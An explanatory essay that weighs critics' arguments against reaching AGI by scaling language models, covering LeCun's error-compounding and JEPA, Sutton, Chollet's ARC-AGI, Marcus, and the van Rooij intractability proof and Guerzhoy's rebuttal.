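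They also imagine a language model trained on everything written by 1633. They expect it to reject Galileo's view that the Earth moves around the Sun, because most of the texts put the Earth at the centre. But a model's predictions depend on the preceding text, not just on which view is most common in its training data, so after a page of Copernicus a good model would predict more arguments that the Earth moves. It is harder to say whether it would prefer those arguments if someone asked it which side was right, but researchers can investigate this by training models only on old texts.

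### What would count as a new explanation

These arguments all depend on what it means for an explanation to go beyond the data. Felin and Holweg write that a language model can't go beyond what its inputs cover. If the inputs cover only what they state word for word, models go beyond them all the time, and Felin and Holweg accept that models produce new sentences. If the inputs also cover whatever someone could build from their ideas, then the libraries of 1907 already covered the equivalence principle, since they had books on gravity, acceleration and falling bodies.

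A useful definition has to fall between these. An explanation could count as new to a model if its training data doesn't state it in any wording and nobody could derive it from that data by routine deduction. "Routine" is vague, but the two sides could agree on what it covers before a test.

In *The Refutability Gap* (2026), Mossel argues that claims of new science by language models fail Popper's requirement that a scientific claim be open to disproof, partly because nobody can verify that a finding is new while the training data remain closed and unsearchable. For the same reason, nobody can disprove a critic's claim that a model must have read the answer somewhere.

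Deutsch rejects tests of AGI for a similar reason. *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity* reports his view that no behavioural test can exist, because an observer can't tell how much of the knowledge was in the input and how much the program created. But when Sam Altman asked him about a future GPT-8 that solves quantum gravity and can explain why it chose the problem and how it reached the solution, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing, The Decoder reports. Quantum gravity is the problem of reconciling general relativity with quantum theory. Nobody has solved it, so the solution presumably would not have been in the input, which makes his answer consistent with his objection to tests. The model's account of its work would be weaker evidence than the solution, since a program trained on many scientists' memoirs could make one up afterwards. A complete record of the work would be stronger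 evidence than such an account.

It is less clear what observation would refute Deutsch's view. He says that AGI requires a program nobody yet knows how to write. If GPT-8 turned out to be an AGI, he could say that OpenAI had found the missing idea, perhaps without recognising it. His 2019 claim about method is easier to refute, because it implies that training toward a fixed, testable objective will not produce a mind that creates explanations. A single new explanation would count heavily against this claim if it came from a model trained only by next-token prediction and reinforcement learning, and if outsiders could search everything the model had learned from to check that it was new. The explanation would not have to be as important as a theory of quantum gravity. Deutsch might also insist that the model choose the problem for itself, since he regards choosing one's motivations as the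 main part of human thinking.

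## The argument that AGI needs a different architecture or way of training

Deutsch's objection applies to any training toward a fixed objective, which covers nearly all the training AI companies do. Other critics propose changes that engineers could make. Yann LeCun wants models to predict something other than tokens. Richard Sutton wants them to learn from what their own actions cause, François Chollet wants them to search for small programs that fit a new problem, and Gary Marcus wants them to work with explicit rules and symbols. All four think a machine could be generally intelligent but doubt that a larger language model would be.

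### Errors that build up

LeCun's best-known argument is one line of arithmetic. A language model writes one token at a time and cannot take any of them back. On the slides that PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes, e is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. If e never changes and the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

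P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

At e = 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time, or once in 23,000 attempts. Lowering e through better training only delays the decline. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) derives a rule of thumb from the formula that the chance of a correct answer falls to half at about 0.7/e tokens. Cutting e from 1% to 0.1% therefore moves that point from 70 tokens to 700.

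Nobody disputes the algebra, but the formula also requires that a model can never repair a mistake, and reasoning models often do. Suppose one writes that 17 × 24 is 398, checks this by subtracting 17 from 17 × 25, gets 408 and corrects itself. The answer contains a wrong number, but it is correct if we judge it by its conclusion. The errors aren't independent either, because the mismatch between 398 and 408 made a correction more likely. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) credits this point to the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that the probability of error can rise and then fall.

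Miranda suggests a model in which reasoning can recover from errors. If a correct line of reasoning has a 1% chance of becoming wrong at each step, and a wrong one has a 10% chance of being corrected, then in the long run the reasoning is correct 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01) of the time, or about 91%, whether the answer has a thousand steps or a million. Miranda proposes testing which model fits real systems better, but reports no results.

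Most tokens are also unlikely to be wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context, while the rest can mostly be predicted from grammar and nearby words. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a 1% chance of being wrong and the others almost none, the whole answer is correct about 40% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues expect the number of higher-risk tokens to grow more slowly than the length of the text, but they infer this from other people's studies and have not measured it.

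Dependence between errors can also make failure more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which every earlier error adds to the risk of the next. If the first step has a 1% chance of failing and the added effect is modest (a coefficient of 0.05), the fiftieth step has about an 11% chance. The model is an illustration and isn't based on data, but a chess game described in the comments on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* shows how this could happen. A commenter had GPT-4 play the chess engine Stockfish and told GPT-4 to check that each move was legal before making it. GPT-4 played well for a long time, then lost track of the board and proposed three illegal moves, including one with a rook it no longer had, which it declared legal after checking.

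GPT-4's check failed because it relied on the same mistaken picture of the board. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) cites growing evidence that models are poor at correcting themselves without outside help, and suggests that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder to fix. An outside checker can catch errors that the model misses. A chess program would have rejected the move, and Lean rejects an invalid step in a proof, so the model can try another.

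LeCun's formula therefore doesn't prove that language models must fail at long tasks, and he seems to know how much it assumes. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that he called independence a strong assumption when he made the argument to Lex Fridman in 2024. Recent models have also made it hard to apply. If a model writes 100,000 tokens in the course of a task and succeeds half the time, the formula implies an error rate of about one in 144,000, and it is easier to believe that the model makes more mistakes than that and repairs most of them. The worry about building on an early mistake is still reasonable for work that nothing can check. (Experiments have found some planning failures too, which come from the training itself and not from accumulated slips.)

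### Predicting representations instead of tokens

LeCun's proposed alternative addresses a different problem. Much of what a camera records is unpredictable and useless, so a system that tried to predict every pixel of a street scene would use much of its capacity on leaves moving in the wind. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), introduced in 2022, predicts a summary of the scene instead. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as a claim about capacity, that a model may do better to predict in an abstract space than to reconstruct every texture and shadow.

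A JEPA for a robot has two main parts. The encoder, E, turns an observation into a list of numbers called an embedding. The predictor, P, takes the current embedding and an action, and predicts the embedding of the next observation. In a slightly simplified form of the equation in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), training reduces

loss = average of ‖P(E(now), action) − E(next)‖² + λR(E)

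An encoder could reduce a picture of a cup on a table to one number, the cup's distance from the edge in centimetres. Suppose the cup is at 30 and a robot is about to push it 10 centimetres toward the edge. The predictor outputs 21, the encoder reduces the next picture to 20, and the squared error is 1. The loss doesn't penalise the encoder for ignoring the pattern on the tablecloth.

An encoder could make prediction perfect by outputting zero for every picture, but the robot would learn nothing. The second term, R, prevents this by penalising embeddings that bunch together, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. To plan, the robot encodes a picture of the goal, uses the predictor on various sequences of actions to predict the embedding each would lead to, and picks the sequence whose final embedding is closest to the goal's.

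Before LeCun left Meta, researchers there had shown that this could work on a small scale. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a robot that ran a version called V-JEPA 2 and moved particular objects on command without having seen them before. LeCun and colleagues published a model for images and language in December 2025. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that this model, with 1.6 billion weights, roughly equalled the best 2-billion-weight models on tests of visual understanding and needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations.

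His company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in early 2026 before it had a product or a research result of its own. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that it "starts with fundamental research" and would not earn money within six months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. So far it has mostly produced theory and small experiments.

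Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports a theorem showing that, under certain conditions, a version of JEPA called LeJEPA recovers the true hidden variables that produce its data, such as an object's position and speed, up to a rotation of the coordinates. The conditions include that the variables follow a bell curve and that the data cover the possible situations fairly evenly. In a test with a simulated two-jointed arm, the embeddings accounted for about 95% of the variation in the joint angles when the arm had moved through all its positions evenly. The figure never exceeded 50% when the data came from an arm pursuing a goal.

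In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun's *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* compared two text models trained on the same collection of text. One, a JEPA, learned to give similar embeddings to two descriptions of the same scene, and the other learned to predict the next token. The researchers tested whether texts that a model treats as similar go with pictures that a vision model treats as similar. For each of 1,024 picture-caption pairs, they found the ten nearest neighbours of the picture and of the caption and counted how many they shared. The JEPA needed 21.6 million training samples to match what next-token prediction achieved with 900 million. A JEPA with 109 million weights eventually scored 0.184, against 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion.

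That is a big saving in data, but even at the better score, fewer than two neighbours in ten agreed. The test also doesn't involve reasoning, and the theory doesn't cover JEPAs that predict the results of actions, which AMI Labs needs for its world models. Adam Brown, a Google DeepMind physicist who debated LeCun, argues that language models already solve olympiad problems that were not in their training data and that their progress shows no sign of levelling off, The Decoder reports. LeCun has not yet shown a JEPA that can do anything like this, but he was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

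### Goals and consequences

Richard Sutton, who worked out much of the theory of reinforcement learning with Andrew Barto in the 1980s, wants machines to learn by pursuing goals. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he argued that a text predictor has no goal, because predicting the next word changes nothing in the world. In his view, it learns what a person would say next, whereas animals learn to predict what will happen. For example, training on thousands of recipes can teach a model that people write "bake for 40 minutes", but it gives the model no feedback on whether a cake baked for that long burned.

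Sutton's alternative is for an agent to act, observe the result and adjust its expectations as it goes. Suppose you expect a drive home to take 30 minutes, but after ten minutes you hit a traffic jam and expect another 35. Temporal-difference learning, the method he and Barto developed, raises the estimate for the whole journey toward 45 minutes without waiting until you get home. Transformer notes that the brain's dopamine system appears to use the same algorithm.

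In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, call for agents that learn from long streams of experience, act in the world in their own way, and reason in terms of what has happened to them. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep over many months. They argue that rewards should also come from the world, because if an expert grades a plan before anyone tries it, training can't favour a better plan whose merits the expert fails to see.

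One of their own examples also supports the other side, because it started with human work. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated some 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. Patel similarly replied to Sutton that imitation provides the knowledge that makes later trial and error practical, as in the earlier example of a 20-step problem.

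Sutton's description fits a model that has only been through pretraining. Companies have since put a lot of work into reinforcement learning. A 2026 coding agent acts, sees whether its tests pass and gets a score, so "has no goal" describes it poorly. However, developers choose the agent's training tasks beforehand, and mostly choose ones that a program can grade within hours. An agent that tried to run a company or develop a scientific theory might wait years for the result.

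Learning from experience also takes a lot of data. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation, according to an article in Transformer. The article's writer qualified for a Florida licence after 50 supervised hours. At 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven over 130,000 times as far on real roads. This ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability, because the cars began with less knowledge than a teenager and a company needs much stronger evidence of safety than a driving examiner does. Still, it suggests that replacing text with experience would not solve the problem Sutskever described, of how to learn more from each example.

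### Learning after release

A related complaint is that language models stop learning once they are released. Their weights are then "frozen in time", as Transformer puts it, and a user's correction has no lasting effect on the model. Sutton thinks an agent has to learn throughout its life because the world is too large for anyone to teach the agent everything in advance.

Continuing to train a model is difficult because the same weights contribute to many abilities. Training it on one firm's accounts can make it worse at French or chemistry, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Mixing the new examples with a large sample of old ones reduces the damage but makes training more expensive. Developers mostly wait and include what they have learned in the next version.

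In the meantime, a model can keep earlier work in its input, or write notes to a file and read them later. This works well enough for facts, such as a client's dislike of phone calls. But a model that reads and writes 50,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token input in 20 working days, and would then have to rely on summaries. Patel has compared relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by having each new pupil read what the last one wrote down. The comparison fits skills that people can't put into words, but it fits office work less well, because well-written instructions are often enough. How much a model can learn to do without changing its weights is an open question, and Chollet's latest test is directly relevant to it.

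### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills comes from his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). It covers a range of tasks and takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differed from that experience. His formula is elaborate, but the main idea is roughly

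intelligence ≈ average of (skill × unfamiliarity of the task) / (prior knowledge + experience)

A chess program that beats everyone after millions of games is very skilled but needed a huge amount of practice, so a child who plays passably after an afternoon may score higher on this measure. Chollet argues that language models score poorly because they store patterns from training and apply them to similar cases, while a new kind of problem requires assembling a new program from familiar pieces. He co-founded Ndea, a company that uses neural networks to guide a search for such programs.

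ARC-AGI-1, which he published with the paper, consists of puzzles on grids of coloured squares. A typical puzzle shows three examples of a grid before and after a change, such as every closed shape turning red, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format, but its puzzles combine several rules or have a rule that depends on context. At least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts.

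In the games of ARC-AGI-3, the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a person. The test squares the ratio, so a model that needs twice as many actions as a person to finish a level earns 25% for it.

| Test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o, 2024 | about 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, December 2024 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times the computation |
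| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, early 2026 | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3, spring 2025 | about 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, early 2026 | 77.1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6, at the March 2026 launch | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7%, or 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter |

ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the same day, and both come from the same model, so the difference between them is not progress over time. The model was tested in two set-ups. The standard set-up is the same for every company's model, and ARC Prize uses the scores from it to compare models. The other set-up uses the adapter, and OpenAI designed the adapter's features for managing the model's context.

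*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), a headline in The Next Web, is one interpretation of the gap. But people remember their earlier thoughts while they play, so a model that loses its reasoning after each move has a handicap that human players don't. If the adapter contains nothing specific to these games, 99.9% is a fair measure of what the whole system can do, though 62.7% remains the right figure for comparing it with rivals. Most of the shortfall disappeared when OpenAI gave the model a better memory, without new learning rules or any change to the weights. This counts against the view that learning an unfamiliar task needs an architecture very different from today's.

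The score is weaker evidence about efficiency in Chollet's sense, because the denominator of his formula includes all the experience a system brings to the test, and OpenAI has not published how many similar games its models practised on. The score shows that GPT-6 Astra learns a new game in about as few moves as a person, after far more preparation than any person gets. A model that is better at puzzles is also not always more useful. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, judged the newer GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many practical ways, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things.

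Chollet has changed his mind about some of this. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, October 2026) reprinted his complaint that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years, but he made it in June 2024, before reasoning models existed. When o3 appeared six months later, he called its ability to adapt to new tasks a real breakthrough and suggested that it worked by searching for a program written in ordinary language. During 2025 he said he had shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five. His criterion doesn't depend on any single test. He says AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. Each edition of ARC-AGI has lasted a shorter time than the one before, which could mean that this point is getting closer, but could also mean that companies have learned to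 train for this kind of puzzle.

### Rules and symbols

Marcus's objection goes back to an experiment he described in 1998. He trained a small network to copy binary numbers from its input to its output, using only even numbers, which end in 0. People who see 0010 become 0010 and 0100 become 0100 assume that 0111 becomes 0111. The network turned the final 1 into a 0. Each output digit had its own weights, and training had never adjusted the weights for the last digit to produce a 1. The rule "output = input" would have worked for any number, because it contains a variable, a symbol that can stand for anything. Marcus concluded that a mind must be able to operate on variables, and that ordinary networks don't reliably learn to do this from examples.

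He thinks the same weakness explains why today's models go wrong outside the range of their training. His examples, in a keynote reported by R&D World, included image generators that mislabel the parts of an elephant. He proposes hybrid systems that join neural networks to explicit rules and specialised parts, because he thinks the mind is not one mechanism. His favourite AI is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Brockman is betting on the opposite approach, one model that handles speech, images and text with small adjustments.

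The tools that language models now use, such as programming languages and Lean, apply exact rules to symbols. A model that needs to copy a million binary numbers can write one line of code that copies them all correctly, odd or even. Marcus counts this as a victory, and in 2025 published an essay titled *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. He has a good case about the system as a whole. Developers added symbolic tools because the tools made the models more reliable, much as he had recommended.

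Marcus is less clearly right about the network. A person who uses a calculator still has to know what to calculate, and in these systems the network chooses and writes the program and interprets the result. It learned to do this through next-token prediction and reinforcement learning, and nobody built variables into it. Performance without tools is therefore a better test of his original claim. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language without Lean. Those proofs are full of statements about any number n, so the networks had learned to use variables well enough for very hard problems. They may not do it as reliably as a program, though, and Marcus can point out that people still want Lean to check the result.

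The number of eminent critics is weaker support for any particular alternative than it appears, because the critics disagree about what to build instead. Sutton praised Marcus in a message for having been the first to "bite the bullet" about the limits of language models, but the two agree about little else. Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods running on more computing power have repeatedly beaten systems into which researchers built their own ideas of how thinking works. Explicit rules are the classic example of such ideas. LeCun, too, would rather have a network learn its abstractions than have researchers write them in.

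### What AI researchers thought of scaling

The figure people cite most often for these doubts comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Its presidential panel surveyed 475 people, most of them at universities, for a March 2025 report on the future of AI research. One question was how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to succeed in yielding AGI. Of those who answered that question, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

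The question did not refer to language models or give a date. A respondent who expected AGI within ten years through some new idea could have answered "very unlikely", so the result is not a verdict on language models or on AGI itself, though people often repeat it as one. The question also did not define "current approaches". Reinforcement learning was decades old by then, but its large-scale use to teach language models to reason had only just begun, and respondents could have disagreed about whether that counted. Participants chose to take part, so the 76% may not represent the whole field.

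Since the report came out, the leading score on ARC-AGI-2 has risen from about 3% to more than 77%, and the software tasks that models can complete have grown from ones that take a skilled person about an hour to ones that take most of a day or longer. Anyone who answered "unlikely" because they expected progress to stall soon was wrong, but those who answered that way because models don't keep learning, or learn too little from each example, have less reason to change their minds. Companies have mostly worked around those problems with notes, tools and more training.

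## The argument that AGI is impossible or computationally out of reach

LeCun, Sutton, Chollet and Marcus all expect some machine to become generally intelligent, but a few critics argue that none will, whatever its architecture. The most mathematical recent version of this argument is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024). They accept that thinking is a form of computation and don't dispute the universality of computation, but they deny that this makes AGI feasible, quoting the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle. They claim to have proved that creating a machine with human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". The proof covers every method of learning from human behaviour, so if it is correct, LeCun's and Chollet's proposals would fail along with language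 models.

### How a solvable problem can take too long

Suppose a courier has to load parcels into two vans so that both carry exactly the same weight. You can check a proposed loading by adding up the weights in each van, but finding one that balances is harder. There are 512 ways to divide ten parcels between two identical vans. Each extra parcel doubles the number, so 30 parcels allow about 537 million ways and 100 parcels about 6 × 10^29. A computer that tried a billion loadings a second would need about half a second to try them all for 30 parcels, 18 years for 60, and 20 trillion years for 100.

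Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. The van problem is NP-hard. There are cleverer methods than trying every loading, but all the known ones take exponential time in the worst cases.

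Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), such a method would let computers break the best encryption and automate the proofs of theorems. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists, but Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) still treated the question as open in June. Calling an NP-hard problem intractable therefore assumes that no fast method exists.

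NP-hard problems can also have easy cases. If every parcel weighs a whole number of kilograms up to 30, a computer can take the parcels one at a time and keep a list of the total weights it can make. With 100 parcels, no total exceeds 3,000 kilograms, so the job takes about 300,000 steps. The dispute over van Rooij and colleagues' proof is largely about whether learning from people might be an easy case of an NP-hard problem.

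### The problem of AI-by-Learning

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like machine from examples. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Ingenia can collect as many as she likes, free of errors, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She can also take it for granted that a suitable program exists. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is this: given samples from a distribution D of situations and behaviours, and a limit K on length, find a program A no longer than K that satisfies

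Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours people might display in that situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a randomly chosen behaviour would look human. Ingenia has to beat that chance by ε(n), and her method has to succeed with probability at least δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

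Suppose a situation takes n = 100 bits to describe and a person might show 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours. A random choice then looks human 1% of the time. If ε and δ are both 1/n², a program that looks human 1.01% of the time meets the standard, and the method needs to find one only once in 10,000 attempts. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set the standard far below AGI, because if meeting even this standard is intractable, then building a convincing imitation of a person must be too.

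### The Ingenia theorem

Their proof is a reduction. It shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which is NP-hard. In that problem, a solver can draw pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. The solver also gets a length limit k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

1. Some efficient program M of length at most k always predicts y correctly, so Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
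2. Every program M of length at most k does hardly better than a coin toss, so Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The solver has to determine which case it is. With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the largest possible advantage over a coin in the second case is 1/2^100, or about 10^-30. The two cases are almost as far apart as possible, but a solver that hasn't found a good program can't easily tell whether none exists or its search missed one. The hardness result comes from Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, which answered a long-standing open question about learning efficient programs.

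Now suppose that someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. It would solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and y as the only human behaviour in it, and set K = k. The chance level is then 1/2.
2. Run the learning method to get a program A.
3. Test A on fresh pairs and record how often it is right.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times and keep the best program.
5. If that program clearly beats 1/2, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

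If no short program beats a coin, the learning method can't find one, and with enough test pairs the answer will almost certainly be right. If a perfect program exists, each run has at least a δ(n) chance of producing something better than a coin. Say that chance is 1 in 100. Then 500 runs all fail with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The procedure uses only a polynomial number of runs and tests, so the whole of it is fast. But Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so the fast learning method can't exist unless every problem in NP has a fast method too. (Hirahara's result uses randomised reductions, so strictly speaking the assumption is that no fast method exists even with the help of random choices.)

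Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any attempt to scale up to situations of human complexity will consume an astronomical amount of time and data. They say a system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, or even a substantial part of one, such as language or reasoning. They call today's systems "decoys", which impress people in casual use but go wrong in exponentially many situations. Building the parts separately wouldn't help, they argue, because anyone who could quickly build and join the parts would have a fast method for building the whole. Van Rooij and Guest have since told psychologists that the Sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI.

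### Two meanings of D

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof uses D in two senses. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, D is whatever distribution a Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle has, as long as a computer can sample from it quickly. The proof therefore does not rule out a method that learns human behaviour but fails on those puzzles.

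The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such source. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have long known that some functions are easy to compute but impossible to learn efficiently from examples.

He illustrates the problem with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. If you replace "AGI" in the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", the mathematics doesn't change, so learning to classify those images should be intractable. Yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. To rule out the possibility that engineers were lucky with a hard problem, he adds the trivial task of learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The same argument would make that intractable too.

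The theorem is like a proof that loading vans is hard in general, which doesn't show that loading today's parcels is hard. Van Rooij and colleagues say their result is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because Ingenia works under ideal conditions. But the proof also makes her task harder by requiring a method that works for every source, and Guerzhoy concludes that the result is not a bound.

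A defender could reply that Ingenia doesn't know the distribution of human behaviour in advance, so she needs a method that works for whatever distribution she finds. This is partly right. Complexity theory can't show that a single fixed case is hard, because some program is the answer and a method that simply printed it would be fast, even though nobody knows what to print. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore had to consider a family of distributions. But they chose a very wide one, and an engineer who knows that her data come from people already knows a lot about them, for example that chess players mostly make legal moves and that photographs contain edges and objects.

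The proof covers only distributions from which a computer can sample quickly, and according to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has implied that this restriction matters. Guerzhoy answers that the restriction still allows strings that no person would produce. It also allows the output of cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backwards to the input, and nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour resembles such output.

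### What a learner brings to the data

Any learner needs some inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some of the answers that fit the data over others. Suppose an unknown rule gives 0 or 1 for each of four inputs, and the learner has seen three of them. Two rules still fit, and they disagree about the fourth input, so every way of guessing is right half the time when averaged over all possible rules. The No Free Lunch theorem generalises this, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from it that any claim that a learner is general presupposes a structured range of tasks. This also applies to claims that people are general learners.

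A learner does well when its bias suits its tasks. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, which suits photographs because a cat looks much the same wherever it appears. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find a bias good enough for AGI. But a proof of impossibility would have to show that no such bias exists, and van Rooij and colleagues' proof doesn't address biases that suit human behavior in particular.

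Children also pose a problem for the theorem's broader conclusions. A child learns to talk and behave like the people around it from far fewer words than a language model is trained on, so at least one physical system starts out with a suitable bias. Engineers may fail to reproduce that bias, but the theorem doesn't measure how hard it is to find the right design.

### Whether the proof can be repaired

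To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and then show that it contains hard puzzles. They could try arguing that people can follow almost any set of instructions with pencil and paper, so human behaviour might include the results of algorithms that are arbitrarily hard to learn.

Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is so limited. If they write down the steps and the training data include them, learning may become much easier, as in Malach's theorem about next-token prediction. But the problem becomes artificial if the data leave the steps out. For example, someone might encrypt letters with a one-time pad, a secret list of random numbers that she uses once and destroys. No machine or other person can learn to predict her encrypted letters without the pad, and we don't consider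 people less intelligent because they can't.

A repaired proof would have to show that the parts of human behaviour a machine can't learn matter for intelligence, without defining intelligence as whatever machines fail to learn. Identifying unlearnable parts isn't enough, because anyone who can freely choose what to leave out of the data can make learning impossible.

Stronger mathematics would solve only part of this problem. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and those could be rare. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima prove that NP is hard on average exactly when it is hard on average to estimate, within a certain factor, the length of the shortest program that fits imperfect data. A result of this kind could answer the objection about rare cases, but it would still concern distributions that mathematicians had defined, and someone would have to show how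 those distributions relate to people.

### What survives of the theorem

One result that still holds is that if some problems in NP have no fast randomised methods, then no fast method can learn from every easily sampled source that a short program could reproduce. This defeats the argument that enough data must lead to AGI because thinking is computable and a good enough learner can learn anything computable. That argument needs a further premise about how learnable human thought is. Malach's theorem doesn't supply one, since it assumes that the training text already spells out the steps.

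Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that anyone who calls it inevitable must prove that a fast procedure for creating it exists and that they have it. That is a reasonable demand of someone who claims certainty, but too much to ask of a forecaster who only thinks AGI likely, because engineers often succeed with methods that aren't guaranteed to work.

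The conclusions about decoys and the coming decades fail because they require the theorem to apply to human behaviour. Even if it did, it couldn't be used to predict when AGI might be built. A theorem of this kind describes how the work grows as n increases without limit, not the size at which the work becomes impractical. In the van example, trying every loading is easy for 30 parcels and hopeless for 100, but we know that from counting the loadings, not from NP-hardness. Van Rooij and colleagues also cite experiments in which careful testing showed AI systems behaving unlike people. Those findings don't depend on the theorem and have to be judged on the experiments themselves.

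A repaired theorem would also be limited to machines that learn from samples of human behaviour. A model that improves by checking its proofs with Lean, a proof-checking program, gets further information from the results of those checks.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), reject the premise that van Rooij and colleagues accept, saying that the human brain is not a machine of any kind. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument before criticising it. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. They argue that the brain is a complex system and that no mathematics can predict such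 systems well enough for engineering, so they conclude that AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex if, among other things, its behaviour depends on more than the last step or two and averaging over many occasions loses information. In a conversation, for example, a remark may refer to a quarrel ten years earlier, and averaging over a thousand other conversations would not help anyone understand it. They conclude that no distribution could give developers adequate training material for language.

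Rapaport mainly replies that building intelligence doesn't require copying a brain. He distinguishes simulation, which produces the same outputs by any method, from emulation, which also follows the same procedure. A calculator simulates a schoolchild's multiplication without writing down digits and carrying them. Most AI researchers want simulation, and Rapaport quotes John McCarthy, a founder of the field: "I don't care about biology. I care about intelligence." Human intelligence also varies, so there is no standard brain to copy, and a machine would only have to fall somewhere within the human range.

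He also doesn't see why an AGI would need exact predictions. Landgrebe and Smith say nobody can build a model that predicts what will happen in a conversation, but people can't predict this either, and they still manage to talk. When Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof, he answers that human drivers aren't that reliable, and that the total number of serious accidents is what matters.

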